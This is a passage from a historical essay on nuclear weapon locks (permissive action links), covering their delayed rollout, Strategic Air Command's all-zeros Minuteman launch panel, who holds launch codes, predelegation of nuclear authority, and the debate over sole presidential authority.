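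With a matching retrofit to the B61 bomb, the system encrypts the whole process of changing a code, so the code stays hidden throughout. Sandia Lab News also lists "no-knowledge systems" among its principles, which presumably means the operator changes a code without learning it. Earlier arrangements limited the harm one person could do by giving him only half the code, whereas under this one he may not know any of it. The same article describes tamper protection built into the equipment, which is sensible if an adversary might find the suitcase easier to steal than the bomb.

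### Devices against accidents

Nuclear weapons contain other mechanisms that block arming, and people often count them as locks. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) treats safety, security and use control as three disciplines with separate origins. Stevens spent three decades as an engineer working to prevent weapon accidents. In his chronology, sensors that detect a warhead's flight arrived in 1958, before the first PAL, and the main programme of improved safety designs began ten years later.

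Accidents drove the safety work. In January 1966 a B-52 bomber collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain and dropped four hydrogen bombs. According to Elliott, the conventional explosives in two of them went off on impact and scattered plutonium over a farming village, and workers removed more than 1,400 tons of contaminated soil. There was no nuclear explosion. A PAL would have made no difference, because it blocks arming and nobody had armed these bombs. Elliott thinks an explosive that does not detonate on impact and a fire-resistant shell around the plutonium would have helped.

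An environmental sensor keeps a weapon from arming until it has gone through the conditions of a real attack. The Genie air-to-air rocket had to accelerate and then decelerate before it would arm, and many bombs would not arm below a set altitude. This prevents an explosion in a warehouse fire or a road crash. It also makes a stolen warhead harder to use without its missile. But a thief who also has the missile can launch it normally, and the sensor will let the warhead arm.

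Stronglinks, the switches that isolate the detonation system until the proper signals arrive, are paired with a weaklink, a component that the weapon cannot detonate without. Engineers design the weaklink to fail early. A typical example is a capacitor that heat destroys. In a fire, the stronglinks must hold until the weaklink fails, after which the weapon cannot detonate even if every other barrier burns through.

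The government does not classify the signal that opens a stronglink, which is the clearest sign that stronglinks are not security devices. Bellovin describes the signal as a pattern of 24 bits, and the switch locks up after a single wrong one. There are 2^24 possible patterns, or about 16.8 million, more than the number of six-digit PAL codes. Lightning is very unlikely to produce the right pattern by chance, but a thief who has read it in a technical report will get it right the first time. Elliott goes too far when he writes that these mechanisms help make a weapon practically unusable without its codes, because they add work for an intruder but only the PAL requires information he cannot look up.

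Engineers nevertheless have to design use control and safety together. In its 1996 manual, the Department of Defense calls them "inseparable" and requires an assessment of whether each use-control design meets the safety requirements. The tamper response, for example, has to damage a weapon quickly from the inside, a short distance from high explosive, without causing the kind of accident that the safety devices exist to prevent.

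### How well the locks would hold

Stein and Feaver made the strongest public claim in 1987. They reported a current belief that a person could have a weapon with the Category D or F system, a set of its drawings and the technical ability of a national laboratory, and still fail to detonate it without the code. If so, the locks of the 1980s met the last and hardest of Wiesner's four objectives.

Eleven years earlier, Admiral Gerald Miller had been much more restrained when he testified at the hearings published in the House Committee on International Relations' *First use of nuclear weapons* (1976). He said the purpose of the PAL programme was to "reduce the probability of an unauthorized nuclear detonation". When members pressed him on how the devices worked, he repeatedly declined to say more because the subject was highly classified.

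The two statements are compatible. Miller was describing a whole family of devices, many of them old, while Stein and Feaver were describing the best. Their claim did not apply to weapons with simpler locks, and as late as 1981 about half of the American weapons in Europe still had mechanical ones. But official claims did not become much stronger as the locks improved, and both the 1996 manual and the Department of Energy's 2024 order still allow for locks that only delay unauthorized use. Officials may be cautious out of habit, because the wording has to cover every weapon, or because they know of weaknesses.

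Outsiders cannot tell how well the barrier works. The government keeps secret how it senses an intruder, along with any record of what happened when the government's own experts tried to get through. There is also no public figure for how often the tamper response has gone off by mistake. Stein and Feaver report a belief rather than a test result. Bellovin judged in 2004 that bypassing Category F did not appear possible, but he admitted in the same talk that he still knew nothing definite about how PALs work.

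Even the strongest claim for the locks is only that they prevent detonation of the weapon as built. A disabled warhead still contains its nuclear material, which a government with its own weapons laboratory might value more than the warhead. The public evidence that the later locks would stop a mutinous unit or a terrorist group is fairly good, since such people would need both rare skills and a run of luck at the first attempt. The evidence that the locks would stop a state with a captured weapon and plenty of time consists almost entirely of assurances from people who could not show their proof.

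## 1962 to 1981: locks that were delayed or left open

Under the plan Kennedy chose in June 1962, nearly every American nuclear weapon committed to NATO would have had a lock by August 1964. The work took until about 1976, and many of the locks were still poor in 1981. Kennedy's order did not cover the long-range missiles in the United States. Those missiles got a coded lock on their launch equipment, but for years their crews could open it without receiving a code from outside.

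### A slipping schedule

Some weapons in Europe apparently had their first locks by the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The White House had recognized in June that the Atomic Energy Commission would need extra money from Congress for the programme. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963), dated 22 March, moved the locks into the government's top category of urgent projects, which normally have first claim on scarce materials and factory time. The need for this step nine months after Kennedy's order suggests that the programme started slowly.

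In a memorandum of 13 November, Kennedy (1963) approved a process for writing safety rules for nuclear weapons. He was still asking for information as basic as a summary of the rules and of the procedures for the locks.

By July 1964 the plan had changed. The Department of Defense's *Letter to McGeorge Bundy from the Deputy Secretary of Defense* (1964) came with a modified schedule that listed a type of device for each weapon system and the requirements for 1964, 1965 and 1966. The original completion date was only a month away, and the work was clearly going to continue past it. Some of the later requirements may have been for weapons that had not yet gone to Europe, so the extra two years may not all have been delay.

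*Briefing to the Gilpatric Committee* (Howard, 1964) reported that December on the programme and a two-team procedure for handling the codes. The committee advised the president on nuclear proliferation and was led by Roswell Gilpatric, who had by then left the Pentagon. The briefing ended with a list of safety standards, one of which required "positive measures" to prevent anyone from deliberately arming or launching a weapon without proper orders. Armed guards, or a rule that nobody may be alone with a weapon, are positive measures just as coded locks are. A commander could therefore meet the standard without a lock, which may help explain why missing locks caused so little alarm.

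At a closed hearing in May 1973, Senator Stuart Symington complained that officials had told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy a couple of years earlier that the PAL system was "all over the world". The committee had since discovered that this was not correct. Symington had just asked whether PALs were locked on weapons in transit, but the published transcript, in the committee's *Military Applications of Nuclear Technology* (1973), omits the answer as classified. Readers of the transcript could not learn how many weapons had locks or whether those locks were closed.

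The Pentagon was much more forthcoming about how it screened people. Its witness, Carl Walske, said that 119,492 people had been in the reliability programme for nuclear duties in 1972. The services had disqualified 3,647 of them, about 3 per cent, including 748 for drug abuse. Symington had recently heard a disturbing account from a sergeant about drugs at a nuclear base in Europe. Some of the disqualified people had presumably been working with weapons before a supervisor or doctor noticed a problem, and a closed lock would have protected the weapons in the meantime.

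Custody arrangements in the United States also depended on guards. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) reports that in January 1969, state National Guard troops manned more than half of the country's active air defence units, some of which had nuclear Nike Hercules missiles. The troops still could not have custody of the warheads because they were not employees of the department. A separate custodial detachment at each site controlled access to the plug that armed the warhead, much as American custodians did for allied crews in Europe.

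### Greece and Turkey, 1974

In July 1974 the military junta in Greece backed a coup in Cyprus, and Turkey invaded the island. According to the Department of Defense's official history, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger and his predecessors had disregarded concerns about domestic politics in Greece and Turkey because both countries were strategically important. The junta collapsed during the crisis, and Turkish forces ended up holding nearly 40 per cent of Cyprus.

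Greece and Turkey both had American nuclear weapons on their soil when they fought each other in 1974. Thomas Reed, who became secretary of the Air Force in 1976, wrote in a 2004 memoir that when two NATO members fought that year, the secretary of defense learned that many tactical weapons had no PAL and that some of the two countries' commanders wanted to get hold of them. Reed does not name the countries, but only Greece and Turkey fit. He was writing thirty years after the event, and he does not say how many weapons were unlocked.

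Chet Holifield and his colleagues had warned of something close to this after touring bases in 1960. They had mainly worried that an ally might use an American weapon against the Soviet Union and start a general war. In 1974 the likelier target was another ally, a situation NATO's plans had not provided for. Twelve years after Kennedy's order, some weapons still had no locks, and custodians and guards had to prevent their unauthorized use.

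The government finished installing PALs about two years after the crisis. Routine administration had not finished the job in the previous twelve years, but whether the crisis sped it up depends on how many weapons still lacked PALs in 1974. The sequence does show that the secretary of defense did not know how incomplete the installation was until he had an urgent reason to ask.

"Finished" also needs some qualification, because the Navy generally did not use PALs at sea, where no foreigners had custody and capture was unlikely. It locked them only when it brought certain weapons, such as nuclear depth charges, ashore. Kennedy had chosen an option that included attack aircraft on carriers in European waters, so this part of his decision seems either to have lapsed or never to have taken full effect.

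A weapon also counted as locked if it had one of the old mechanical locks. Peter Stein and Peter Feaver reported that about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had these locks in 1981, nineteen years after the order. A thief who had a day or so alone with such a weapon could open the lock by guessing the combination.

Most of the weapons known to have had mechanical locks were short-range, including artillery shells and demolition charges. They were useful only near the front, so the weapons most likely to be captured tended to have the weakest locks. The reason was probably engineering more than neglect. Designers buried the better locks deep inside the weapon, so adding them to old weapons meant rebuilding thousands, and it must often have made sense to wait for a new weapon instead.

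### Eight zeros on the launch panel

The Minuteman, an intercontinental missile kept in an underground silo, first went on alert during the Cuban missile crisis. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman*, dated 10 August 1963, postponed the decision on whether to lock the missile until officials had considered a feasibility report. The force grew to 1,000 missiles while Robert McNamara was secretary of defense, and he later said he had personally made sure they had locks.

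Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, told McNamara in January 2004 that the locks had been worthless. Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, writes that Strategic Air Command installed them but "quietly decided" to set them all to zeros. Under the launch checklist, his crew had to make sure that nobody had accidentally dialled in any digit other than zero. According to Blair, McNamara replied, "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged. Who the hell authorized that?"

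Only Blair reported that conversation, and he offered no document showing that the command chose zeros to defeat the safeguard. The common claim that the Air Force defied Kennedy's order is also wrong, because the order applied only to NATO weapons. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) is more cautious, attributing to Blair the charge that the Air Force violated the "spirit" of the 1962 directive.

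Blair's essay attracted wide press attention in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. According to Nextgov, the military replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile. The military also said, according to the blog Commonplace Facts (2020), that a launch requires two separate processes: the crew must first enable, or unlock, the missile, and then two launch centres must command it to fire. It added that the codes for this are not stored in the launch centres. These details are given in the present tense, but Blair's claim was about the years before 1977.

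Blair (2015) answered by quoting the Air Force's own unclassified Minuteman manual, in a revision dated June 1973. It includes a picture of the launch enable panel, which had eight thumbwheels, small numbered dials for entering a code. The crew was to leave them at 00000000 under "normal conditions". To enable the missiles, an officer turned a switch 45 degrees to the right. The checklist had no step for changing the thumbwheels first and did not mention an unlock code.

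The March 1978 revision adds a step, 16A, in which a crew member inserts an unlock code before turning the switch. Blair says this is the first mention of unlock codes in a series of manuals that began in 1962.

| | Manual of June 1973 | Manual of March 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal position of the thumbwheels | 00000000 | P7P7P7P7P7P7 |
| Before turning the enable switch | No code to enter | The crew dials in an unlock code |
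| Source of the code | Already in the launch centre | The launch order from higher authority |

The last row depends partly on Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which was secret when it was written. The passage Blair reproduces describes a plan to remove the launch enable code from the launch control centre (LCC) and so "eliminate the LCC's independent launch capability". The command could have removed the code in 1977 only if it had been there before.

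The Air Force's denial may still be literally true. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to a second panel, which transmitted the command to the missiles. The equipment may have held a real code that the crew never saw, and the zeros may have been only the dial setting at which the panel released it. In that case, no missile ever received eight zeros as its code. But the zeros may also have been the code itself, as Blair believed. The passages he quotes fit both readings.

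Whether the zeros are the code itself or the position that releases it makes little difference to security. Eight decimal dials have 100 million settings, and a thief trying one a second would need more than three years to get through them, but that protection disappears if the right setting is printed in the manual. The documents support Blair's claim that before 1977 the crew needed no secret from outside to enable its missiles, which is the point that matters for unauthorized launch. The Air Force told Congress that crews in the 1970s had to receive a code, but this was true only at the end of the decade.

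Soon after Blair's 2004 essay appeared, Steven Bellovin corrected a different part of the story. The essay was subtitled "The Case of the Missing 'Permissive Action Links'", but the panel was a launch-control lock, not a PAL, so the zeros are not evidence that anyone left the PALs on weapons in Europe open. Bellovin added that the code did not particularly surprise him, given the Pentagon's fear that a lock might prevent a proper launch.

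Strategic Air Command also opened real PALs, though with better reason. Blair (2014), in *MAD Fiction*, a review of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, explains that bombs in storage on an air base had closed PALs. When crews loaded the bombs onto alert aircraft, they opened the PALs by zeroing them and relied on a coded cockpit switch that controlled the bomb bay, so the crew still needed a code to release a bomb. Before 1977, no comparable closed lock prevented a Minuteman crew from launching.

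The case is relevant to locks on weapons even though the enable panel was not one. A secretary of defense could order a lock and wrongly believe for years that it was working, because the people it was supposed to restrain also set the code. An inspector who checked only that every launch centre had an enable panel would have missed the problem.

### The case for leaving the lock open

Blair thought Strategic Air Command worried far less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock interfering with a real order. The command had serious grounds for worrying about the lock. The Department of Defense's custody history states that quick reaction and swift release are "not by any means compatible" with protection against an inadvertent launch.

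The most serious failure was the one General Lemnitzer had described in 1962, the loss of a headquarters that held the codes. A mechanical fault that disables one missile in a hundred would make ten missiles unusable in a force of 1,000, but a missing code could make the whole force unusable.

Secret studies suggested that the command posts were very vulnerable. Schlosser obtained several of these studies, and according to Blair they all concluded that a few Soviet weapons could kill the American leadership and destroy its means of sending orders. A missile from a submarine off the coast might arrive in six minutes. As a backup, Strategic Air Command kept a command post called Looking Glass in the air at all times. Blair, who served in its unit in the early 1970s, writes that nobody there had much confidence that it would survive or could transmit the launch order.

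The command could also point to other barriers to an unauthorized launch. Each launch centre had two officers, and a prompt launch required a second centre to agree. A single crew's vote could launch all fifty missiles in its squadron after at least thirty minutes, but any of the other four crews could veto it.

The Navy reached a similar conclusion about its missile submarines, which are hard to contact by radio. A launch required several keys, orders over the public address system and the participation of most of the crew. In 1997, the Navy was still only planning to add a coded lock.

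This reasoning is good, but it does not quite justify the zeros. As Jerome Wiesner had argued in 1962, a crew that must wait for an order loses little if the code arrives in the same message. Launch orders have included an unlock code since 1977 and, by Blair's account, are still no longer than a tweet. Requiring a code does harm when the order arrives without a correct one. This could happen if the message was garbled, if someone made a mistake when changing the codes, or if the surviving commander had the authority to order a launch but not the code. The last case is the most serious, and the command could have reduced that risk by giving the code to more commanders. That would have weakened the lock much less than leaving the code in every launch centre.

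The other barriers were also weaker than they looked. According to Blair, crew members often slept on duty, which left one officer alone with the controls, and their superiors ignored it. The first Minuteman manual, from 1962, warned that when a certain alarm went off, about half the conditions for a launch had been met, and "a single error or additional malfunction" could start a countdown. The crew could prevent this for about two hours and forty minutes by putting the missile through a calibration. At the time, the Air Force was assuring the public that the missile was perfectly safe.

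It was up to the president and the secretary of defense to decide whether the country should run a greater risk of a failed launch or of an unauthorized one. Strategic Air Command may have been right to worry more about a failed launch in the early 1960s, when communications were at their worst. But if Blair's account of McNamara is accurate, the command never had to argue this to him, because he thought the decision had already been made in favor of preventing an unauthorized launch.

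### Rivet Save

A plan to save money ended the arrangement. With five crews for every fifty missiles, a force of 1,000 needed 100 launch centres and 200 officers on duty at all times. Strategic Air Command wanted fewer officers. Each would have to go on alert more often, so the Air Force decided to let one member of each crew sleep during the shift.

This conflicted with the two-man rule, which required two qualified people to watch each other whenever they were near nuclear weapons or their controls. With one officer asleep, the other was effectively alone. Strategic Air Command needed a technical safeguard to replace the sleeping officer's supervision, and the Rivet Save programme supplied it.

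According to the command's history, technicians on the programme removed the launch enable code from the launch centre and installed a new panel that could enable the missiles only after the crew entered an unlock code. The unlock code would come in the emergency action message that authorized a launch. Until it arrived, neither a lone officer nor a whole crew could make the missiles accept a launch command.

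Rivet Save therefore added one safeguard and weakened another. Since crews had been sleeping anyway, the trade was probably worthwhile. Commanders in Europe had made a similar trade when they accepted PALs in return for more freedom to disperse their weapons.

Blair implied that his own efforts led to the change. After he left the Air Force in 1974, he pressed it to take the threat of terrorists seizing a launch centre seriously, first in letters and then through members of Congress. In 1977 he and Garry Brewer published an article, *The Terrorist Threat to World Nuclear Programs*, that called for activating the locks. "The locks were activated in 1977," Blair wrote in his essay, without saying that the article was the reason. Bellovin did connect the two events, describing the official reaction to the article as apparently swift.

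The article alone is unlikely to have been the cause. The Air Force had to design and build a new panel and install it in about 100 underground centres, and that work must have been well under way before 1977 if the panels were in service by the end of that year. Blair's earlier letters and the questions from Congress may have helped, but the passage he later published from the command's history gives the sleeping crew member as the reason.

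By 1977, Strategic Air Command had found that leaving a lock open cost it money, because somebody had to stay awake beside it. It had not lost the argument for readiness, since communications were in as much danger as when the crews' dials were set to zero, and Soviet submarines were still off the coast.

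## Who held the codes, from the 1950s to the present

When Strategic Air Command removed the enabling code from its Minuteman launch centres in 1977, the code moved to a higher level of command, but not to the president. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, writes that high-level military command centres hold all the codes that bomber, missile and submarine crews need to release their weapons; the president has a card to prove his identity.

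### The president's card

American weapons of the early 1950s had no codes. The government controlled them by storing them in pieces, with the military holding the casings and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission holding the nuclear cores. In *The President and the Bomb*, Wellerstein (2016) connects this arrangement with Harry Truman's view that the bomb was not a military weapon and that only an elected civilian should decide to use it. The arrangement ended as engineers began sealing the core inside the weapon and planners began to fear a surprise attack. By the end of Eisenhower's presidency, the military had about 90 per cent of the stockpile. Control then depended on officers waiting for the president's order and recognizing it when it came.

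Kennedy was not sure that officers in the Pentagon's war room would recognize an order from him. In January 1962 his naval aide, Tazewell Shepard, drew up questions for General Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, about what the president should say to the war room to order an immediate strike and how the officers there could know that the caller was the president. The National Security Archive's *Bill Clinton-Boris Yeltsin Discussions of the Nuclear Football* (2018), a collection of documents on the briefcase that a military aide carries near the president, includes the questions.

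This briefcase, the "football", contains war plans, emergency orders and instructions for reaching the Pentagon. William Manchester reported in 1967 that it also contained launch codes. The Archive doubts this because the Pentagon held those codes closely, but the mistake has persisted. In 2008 Vice President Dick Cheney told a television interviewer that the football "contains the nuclear codes". The mistake also appears in a photo caption in a history of the football by Burr (2025), an analyst at the Archive, although Burr's text describes the president's codes as proof of identity.

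An early description may have added to the confusion. George McNally, a former head of the White House communications office, compared the system in 1965 to "a dollar bill torn in half", with one half at the Pentagon and the other with the president. If that were true of the unlocking codes, the Pentagon could not launch anything without the president's half. But in Blair's account, the weapons do not require the president's code. The war room asks him for the code on his card, and if it matches, officers send out a launch order using codes they already have.

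Presidents have been careless with the card. Jimmy Carter left his in clothes that went to the dry cleaner's, Ronald Reagan's turned up in a shoe after surgeons operated on him in 1981, and Bill Clinton lost his. None of these lapses gave anyone a usable weapon, because whoever found the card would still have had to reach the war room and pass for the president. The greater danger was that the president might have been unable to prove his identity during an attack.

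### Custody below the president

When the codes in a launch order match those in a missile crew's safe, the crew assumes that the president authorized the order. But the match shows only that the order came from someone who holds the codes, and according to Blair, the war room and its alternates hold them all.

Strategic Command, the Nebraska headquarters that now runs the long-range forces, is one of the alternate command posts. Another is the president's airborne command post, a militarized Boeing 747. It has the codes for a launch order and can transmit the order directly to the forces, trailing a five-mile antenna to reach submarines.

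Less is public about the PAL codes for weapons in Europe. The military has apparently distributed them fairly widely, though not to the people in charge of individual weapons. At least some air bases keep PAL codes, apparently in encrypted form, and rank them among the first things to destroy in an emergency. If a base stores both weapons and codes, an attacker could capture them together, so security depends on the encryption as well as the lock.

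The military also divides codes between people. To open an early four-digit lock, two custodians each dialled half of the code on a decoder cabled to the weapon, and the lock took between thirty seconds and two and a half minutes to open. The Nuclear Weapon Archive describes a later version in which two different codes must be entered at the same time or close together. Dividing the code stops one dishonest or unstable person from opening the lock alone, but it doesn't stop two people who agree to break the rules. It also prevents an honest crew from opening the lock if either code holder is missing.

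To take a code back, the owner has to relock the weapon and change its code. Donald Cotter, the former Pentagon official, wrote in 1987 that the management scheme allowed "recall of control during and after a crisis", but he did not explain how. Recall is presumably easier with a bomb in a guarded vault than with an artillery shell that troops have taken forward, because someone has to reach the shell with the right equipment.

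### Too many holders or too few

Cotter wrote that the government may lose control of the codes if it distributes them too widely, but if it keeps them at too few places, an enemy may destroy them all. He wrote that the designers of the scheme gave high priority to surviving an attack.

In 1987 Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, made a notional estimate that Soviet planners would count about 143 sites in the highest-priority group of American national command targets. A country that could target that many sites could easily target five.

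A small calculation shows the drawbacks of each choice. Suppose five people can take part in releasing a code. In a crisis, there is a 90% chance that each person can be reached and a 5% chance that an adversary has compromised them, perhaps by bribing them or stealing what they hold. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that whether one person is reachable or compromised doesn't affect the chances for the others.

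If the rules require any m of the five people, the code is available when at least m can be reached. The probability of this is the sum, for i from m to 5, of C(5, i) × 0.9^i × 0.1^(5−i), where C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i people out of five. The same formula, with 0.05 in place of 0.9 and 0.95 in place of 0.1, gives the chance that an adversary has compromised enough of them to release the code.

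| People required | Code available | Code compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.999% | 22.6% |
| Any two | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| Any three | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| Any four | 91.9% | 0.003% |
| All five | 59.0% | about 3 in 10 million |

When any one person can release the code, it is almost always available, but the adversary has better than a one in five chance of getting it. When all five must take part, theft is nearly impossible, and so is reliable use. The middle of the table looks much better than either end. Requiring three people instead of one costs less than one percentage point of availability and makes a compromise about 195 times less likely. (Cryptographers call a secret divided in this way a threshold key, and some proposals for locking AI models would use one.)

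Independence is the weakest assumption. An enemy who attacks one command post will probably attack the others within a few minutes. If there is a 10 per cent chance that an attack cuts off all five people, the code cannot be available more than 90 per cent of the time, however few of them the rules require. Shared weaknesses also raise the risk of theft, since the five may use the same courier or the same kind of safe. If there is a 1 per cent chance that one such weakness exposes everyone, the risk under the three-person rule rises from 0.12 to about 1.1 per cent. Under the five-person rule it rises from 3 in 10 million to 1 in 100, which removes most of the benefit of requiring five people.

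By Blair's account, the American long-range forces are close to the first row of the table, because each of several command centres can send a complete order by itself. A rule that no one may be alone with the codes reduces the risk inside each centre, but it offers little protection if the whole centre acts without the president or an intruder gets into its computers.

### Authority given in advance

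A spare set of codes is useful after the president's death only if someone has permission to use it. Commanders had that permission years before the first PAL through predelegation, in which a president authorizes them in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated emergencies.

In the mid-1950s, Eisenhower gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons to defend American airspace, and in May 1957 he signed a broader authorization. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, published the detailed instructions that followed, though the government had blacked out parts of them. The authorized commanders included the heads of Strategic Air Command and of the American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. They could use nuclear weapons if, for example, a submarine launched missiles at the United States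 or Soviet forces mounted a major assault on a large American force abroad. Their authority lasted only until they could communicate with the president or his successor.

Eisenhower repeatedly revised the drafts to make them stricter. In June 1958 he objected that giving such authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and he later insisted that the top commanders not pass it down without his approval. Only six or seven of them were to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles expected the instructions to leak anyway. He feared that allied governments would then restrict American weapons on their soil or try to expel American forces.

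McGeorge Bundy summarized the rules for Lyndon Johnson in a September 1964 memorandum, which the National Security Archive has published. Commanders could use nuclear weapons without consulting the president against military targets, such as incoming bombers, in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas. Eisenhower had considered this much less serious than a strike on land, because the targets were far from civilians. In the other emergencies, a commander had to make every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" to reach the president.

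The head of Strategic Air Command had instructions to attack the Soviet Union if Soviet strategic forces attacked the United States and nobody could reach the president. Commanders overseas could strike the forces attacking them but could not automatically strike Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack. That limit was meant to keep a battle over Berlin from turning into a general war, but it assumed that the Soviet Union would also hold back. The instructions mostly did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks. Burr points out that if a conventional invasion overwhelmed American forces in West Germany, their commander could have been the first to use nuclear weapons.

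Kennedy tacitly kept these rules in force, and Johnson approved essentially the same ones in March 1964. The public did not know. When Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, raised the subject in that year's election campaign, Johnson denied that any such authority existed. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record.

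Kennedy ordered locks in 1962 to prevent the use of nuclear weapons without the president's permission, but several of his commanders already had that permission. The two policies were compatible only if those commanders also had the codes. If a commander in Europe had the code for his weapons, the lock restrained the allied pilots and American custodians below him, but not him. Nobody outside the government knows how it handled the codes for each command. At Strategic Air Command the problem hardly arose before the 1970s, because its missile crews could enable their weapons without a code from outside.

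Predelegation changed central control without ending it, because the rules were narrow and applied to few commanders. The president made the decision before an attack, but during one it might have passed to an officer who had read a secret document and believed its conditions had been met. A false report and a broken telephone line together could have convinced him that they had.

Blair writes that presidents up to Reagan delegated this authority extensively and that the government rolled back the delegation at the end of the Cold War. The extent of the rollback is uncertain. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, published when the first documents came out in 1998, reports that the Clinton White House refused to comment but cites unnamed sources who said that some elements of the delegation still existed.

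### Submarines and the British navy

The US Navy has never relied on locked PALs to protect its submarine missiles, partly because there is little risk of foreign custody or capture at sea.

The other reason was that submarines are hard to reach by radio, because water blocks most signals. The extremely low frequency signals that penetrate furthest could carry about one bit a minute after error correction. At that rate, a twelve-digit code of about 40 bits takes 40 minutes to send, and a 150-character launch order would take more than twelve hours. Faster signals reach a submarine only if it rises or trails an antenna near the surface. A lock that needed a code from outside would therefore have added a serious risk to the force meant to survive a surprise attack.

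Without such a lock, a crew had everything it needed to launch. The navy relied on elaborate procedures to make a conspiracy impractical. These procedures protect well against one unstable officer, who would need dozens of people to cooperate, but less well against a captain who persuades his crew that a false order is real.

The navy added a coded launch-control lock in the 1990s (Blair says 1997), and the code for it comes in the launch order. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed and a surprise attack on American command posts was much less likely, so the lock carried less risk than it would have twenty years earlier. Crews are still part of the safeguards too, and Blair writes that they would surface to confirm a launch order that arrived without any earlier increase in alert.

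Britain still relies on people and procedure. The BBC reported in 2007 that the Royal Air Force armed its last nuclear bombs, withdrawn in 1998, with a cylindrical key like those used for bicycle locks. British submarine crews can launch their missiles without a code from outside. When officials considered locks in the 1960s, the Royal Navy objected that it would be invidious to suggest that senior officers might defy clear orders.

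Besides pride, Britain had a practical reason not to require a code from London to launch its submarine missiles. Britain is small, its command posts are close together, and a few missiles could destroy them all soon after the first warning. Each prime minister therefore writes a letter by hand telling the submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the British government, and they may open it only then. If the missiles needed a code from London, a commander whose letter ordered retaliation might be unable to carry it out. Britain has in effect chosen an extreme form of predelegation, with the discipline of the crew on patrol as its safeguard.

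### Sole authority

A coded lock gives whoever holds the code control over the weapon, but it doesn't check whether an order is wise or legal, or whether the person who gave it is sane. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an American missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. According to Wellerstein, the Air Force removed him because such questions threatened the credibility of the whole deterrent.

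American policy leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that he may consult his military advisers but does not need their agreement, and that they must then transmit and carry out his order. The secretary of defense cannot veto the order either, although many people believe that the secretary has to confirm it.

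Supporters of sole authority say it keeps the decision with an elected civilian. When the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, suggested in 1994 that both countries give up their footballs, Clinton defended his as a "double check" that only an elected civilian could decide. Supporters also say sole authority is faster, which matters because the president may have only minutes before enemy missiles arrive. If two officials had to agree, one might be dead or out of reach, or they might disagree. With the invented figures above, requiring two people who are each reachable nine times in ten reduces the chance of a decision from 90 to 81 per cent. Wellerstein notes that an enemy who knew about the second approver might find the threat of retaliation less credible.

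Critics answer that speed matters much less if the United States strikes first. They also doubt that one person can decide well in the time available. Blair reports that a president might get a 30-second briefing and then have six minutes or less to choose, under pressure from officers who expect him to retaliate. The attack might be a false alarm. Kennedy said in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the president to have this decision and that "history had given him this power".

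Some generals have said they would refuse an illegal order, but Blair finds this a weak reassurance. The war room normally sends the order straight to the crews, so Strategic Command would receive it at the same moment and almost certainly could not stop the launch in time. The generals also spoke only of illegal orders and did not explain what would make one illegal. And an officer corps that felt free to overrule the president would undermine the civilian control that sole authority is supposed to protect.

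Blair prefers a proposal by Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman for orders to use nuclear weapons first. The secretary of defense would confirm that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. If this were only a written rule, it would work only if the war room waited for both officials. To enforce it with a lock, the government would have to take complete codes away from the war room and its alternates and give part of the code to the two officials. That would make it harder for the command centres to retaliate after an attack on Washington, unless retaliation had separate codes. But crews would then have two kinds of valid code, and whoever held the retaliation codes could use them for a first strike.

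The government has not changed the policy. The Department of Defense told Congress in 2024 that the president "remains the sole authority to direct U.S. nuclear employment", as Knight-Boyle reports. In March 2025, with one party controlling both the White House and Congress, Burr judged that meaningful reform was unlikely for the foreseeable future. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes an effort to replace much of the command system, which exists to support the president's authority and by some estimates includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Hays (2026) reports in *On the Precipice* that the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 states that artificial intelligence should not compromise "the principle requiring positive human actions" in executing a presidential decision. This statement preserves a human role in carrying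 out the order but gives nobody a right to refuse it.

In April 2026 a retired CIA analyst claimed that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had stopped President Trump from accessing the nuclear codes. The claim is unverified, and International Business Times' *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* points out that it conflicts with the established procedure, which gives the chairman no power to refuse. The claim also repeats the old mistake that a president must obtain the codes to order a strike, when he needs only to identify himself and give the order.

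A bill pending in both chambers of Congress as of August 2026 would forbid the government to spend money on a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. Versions of the bill go back to at least 2017. The current one, as quoted in Sirota's *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*, counts any strike as first use unless the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have first confirmed to the president that a nuclear strike has hit the United States or an ally. Read strictly, that would also rule out launching while enemy missiles are still in flight, which is mainly what the president's sole authority is meant to allow. Resistbot complained in *One Person Can Start a Nuclear War*, a petition supporting the bill, that it had no Republican cosponsors.

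Even if Congress passed the bill, the war room would still hold the codes and the locks would still accept them. The bill would give officers a legal reason to refuse an order, but its effect would depend on whether they refused in the few minutes before the order reached the crews.

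## 1971 to 2016: locks offered to other states, and weapons left on foreign soil

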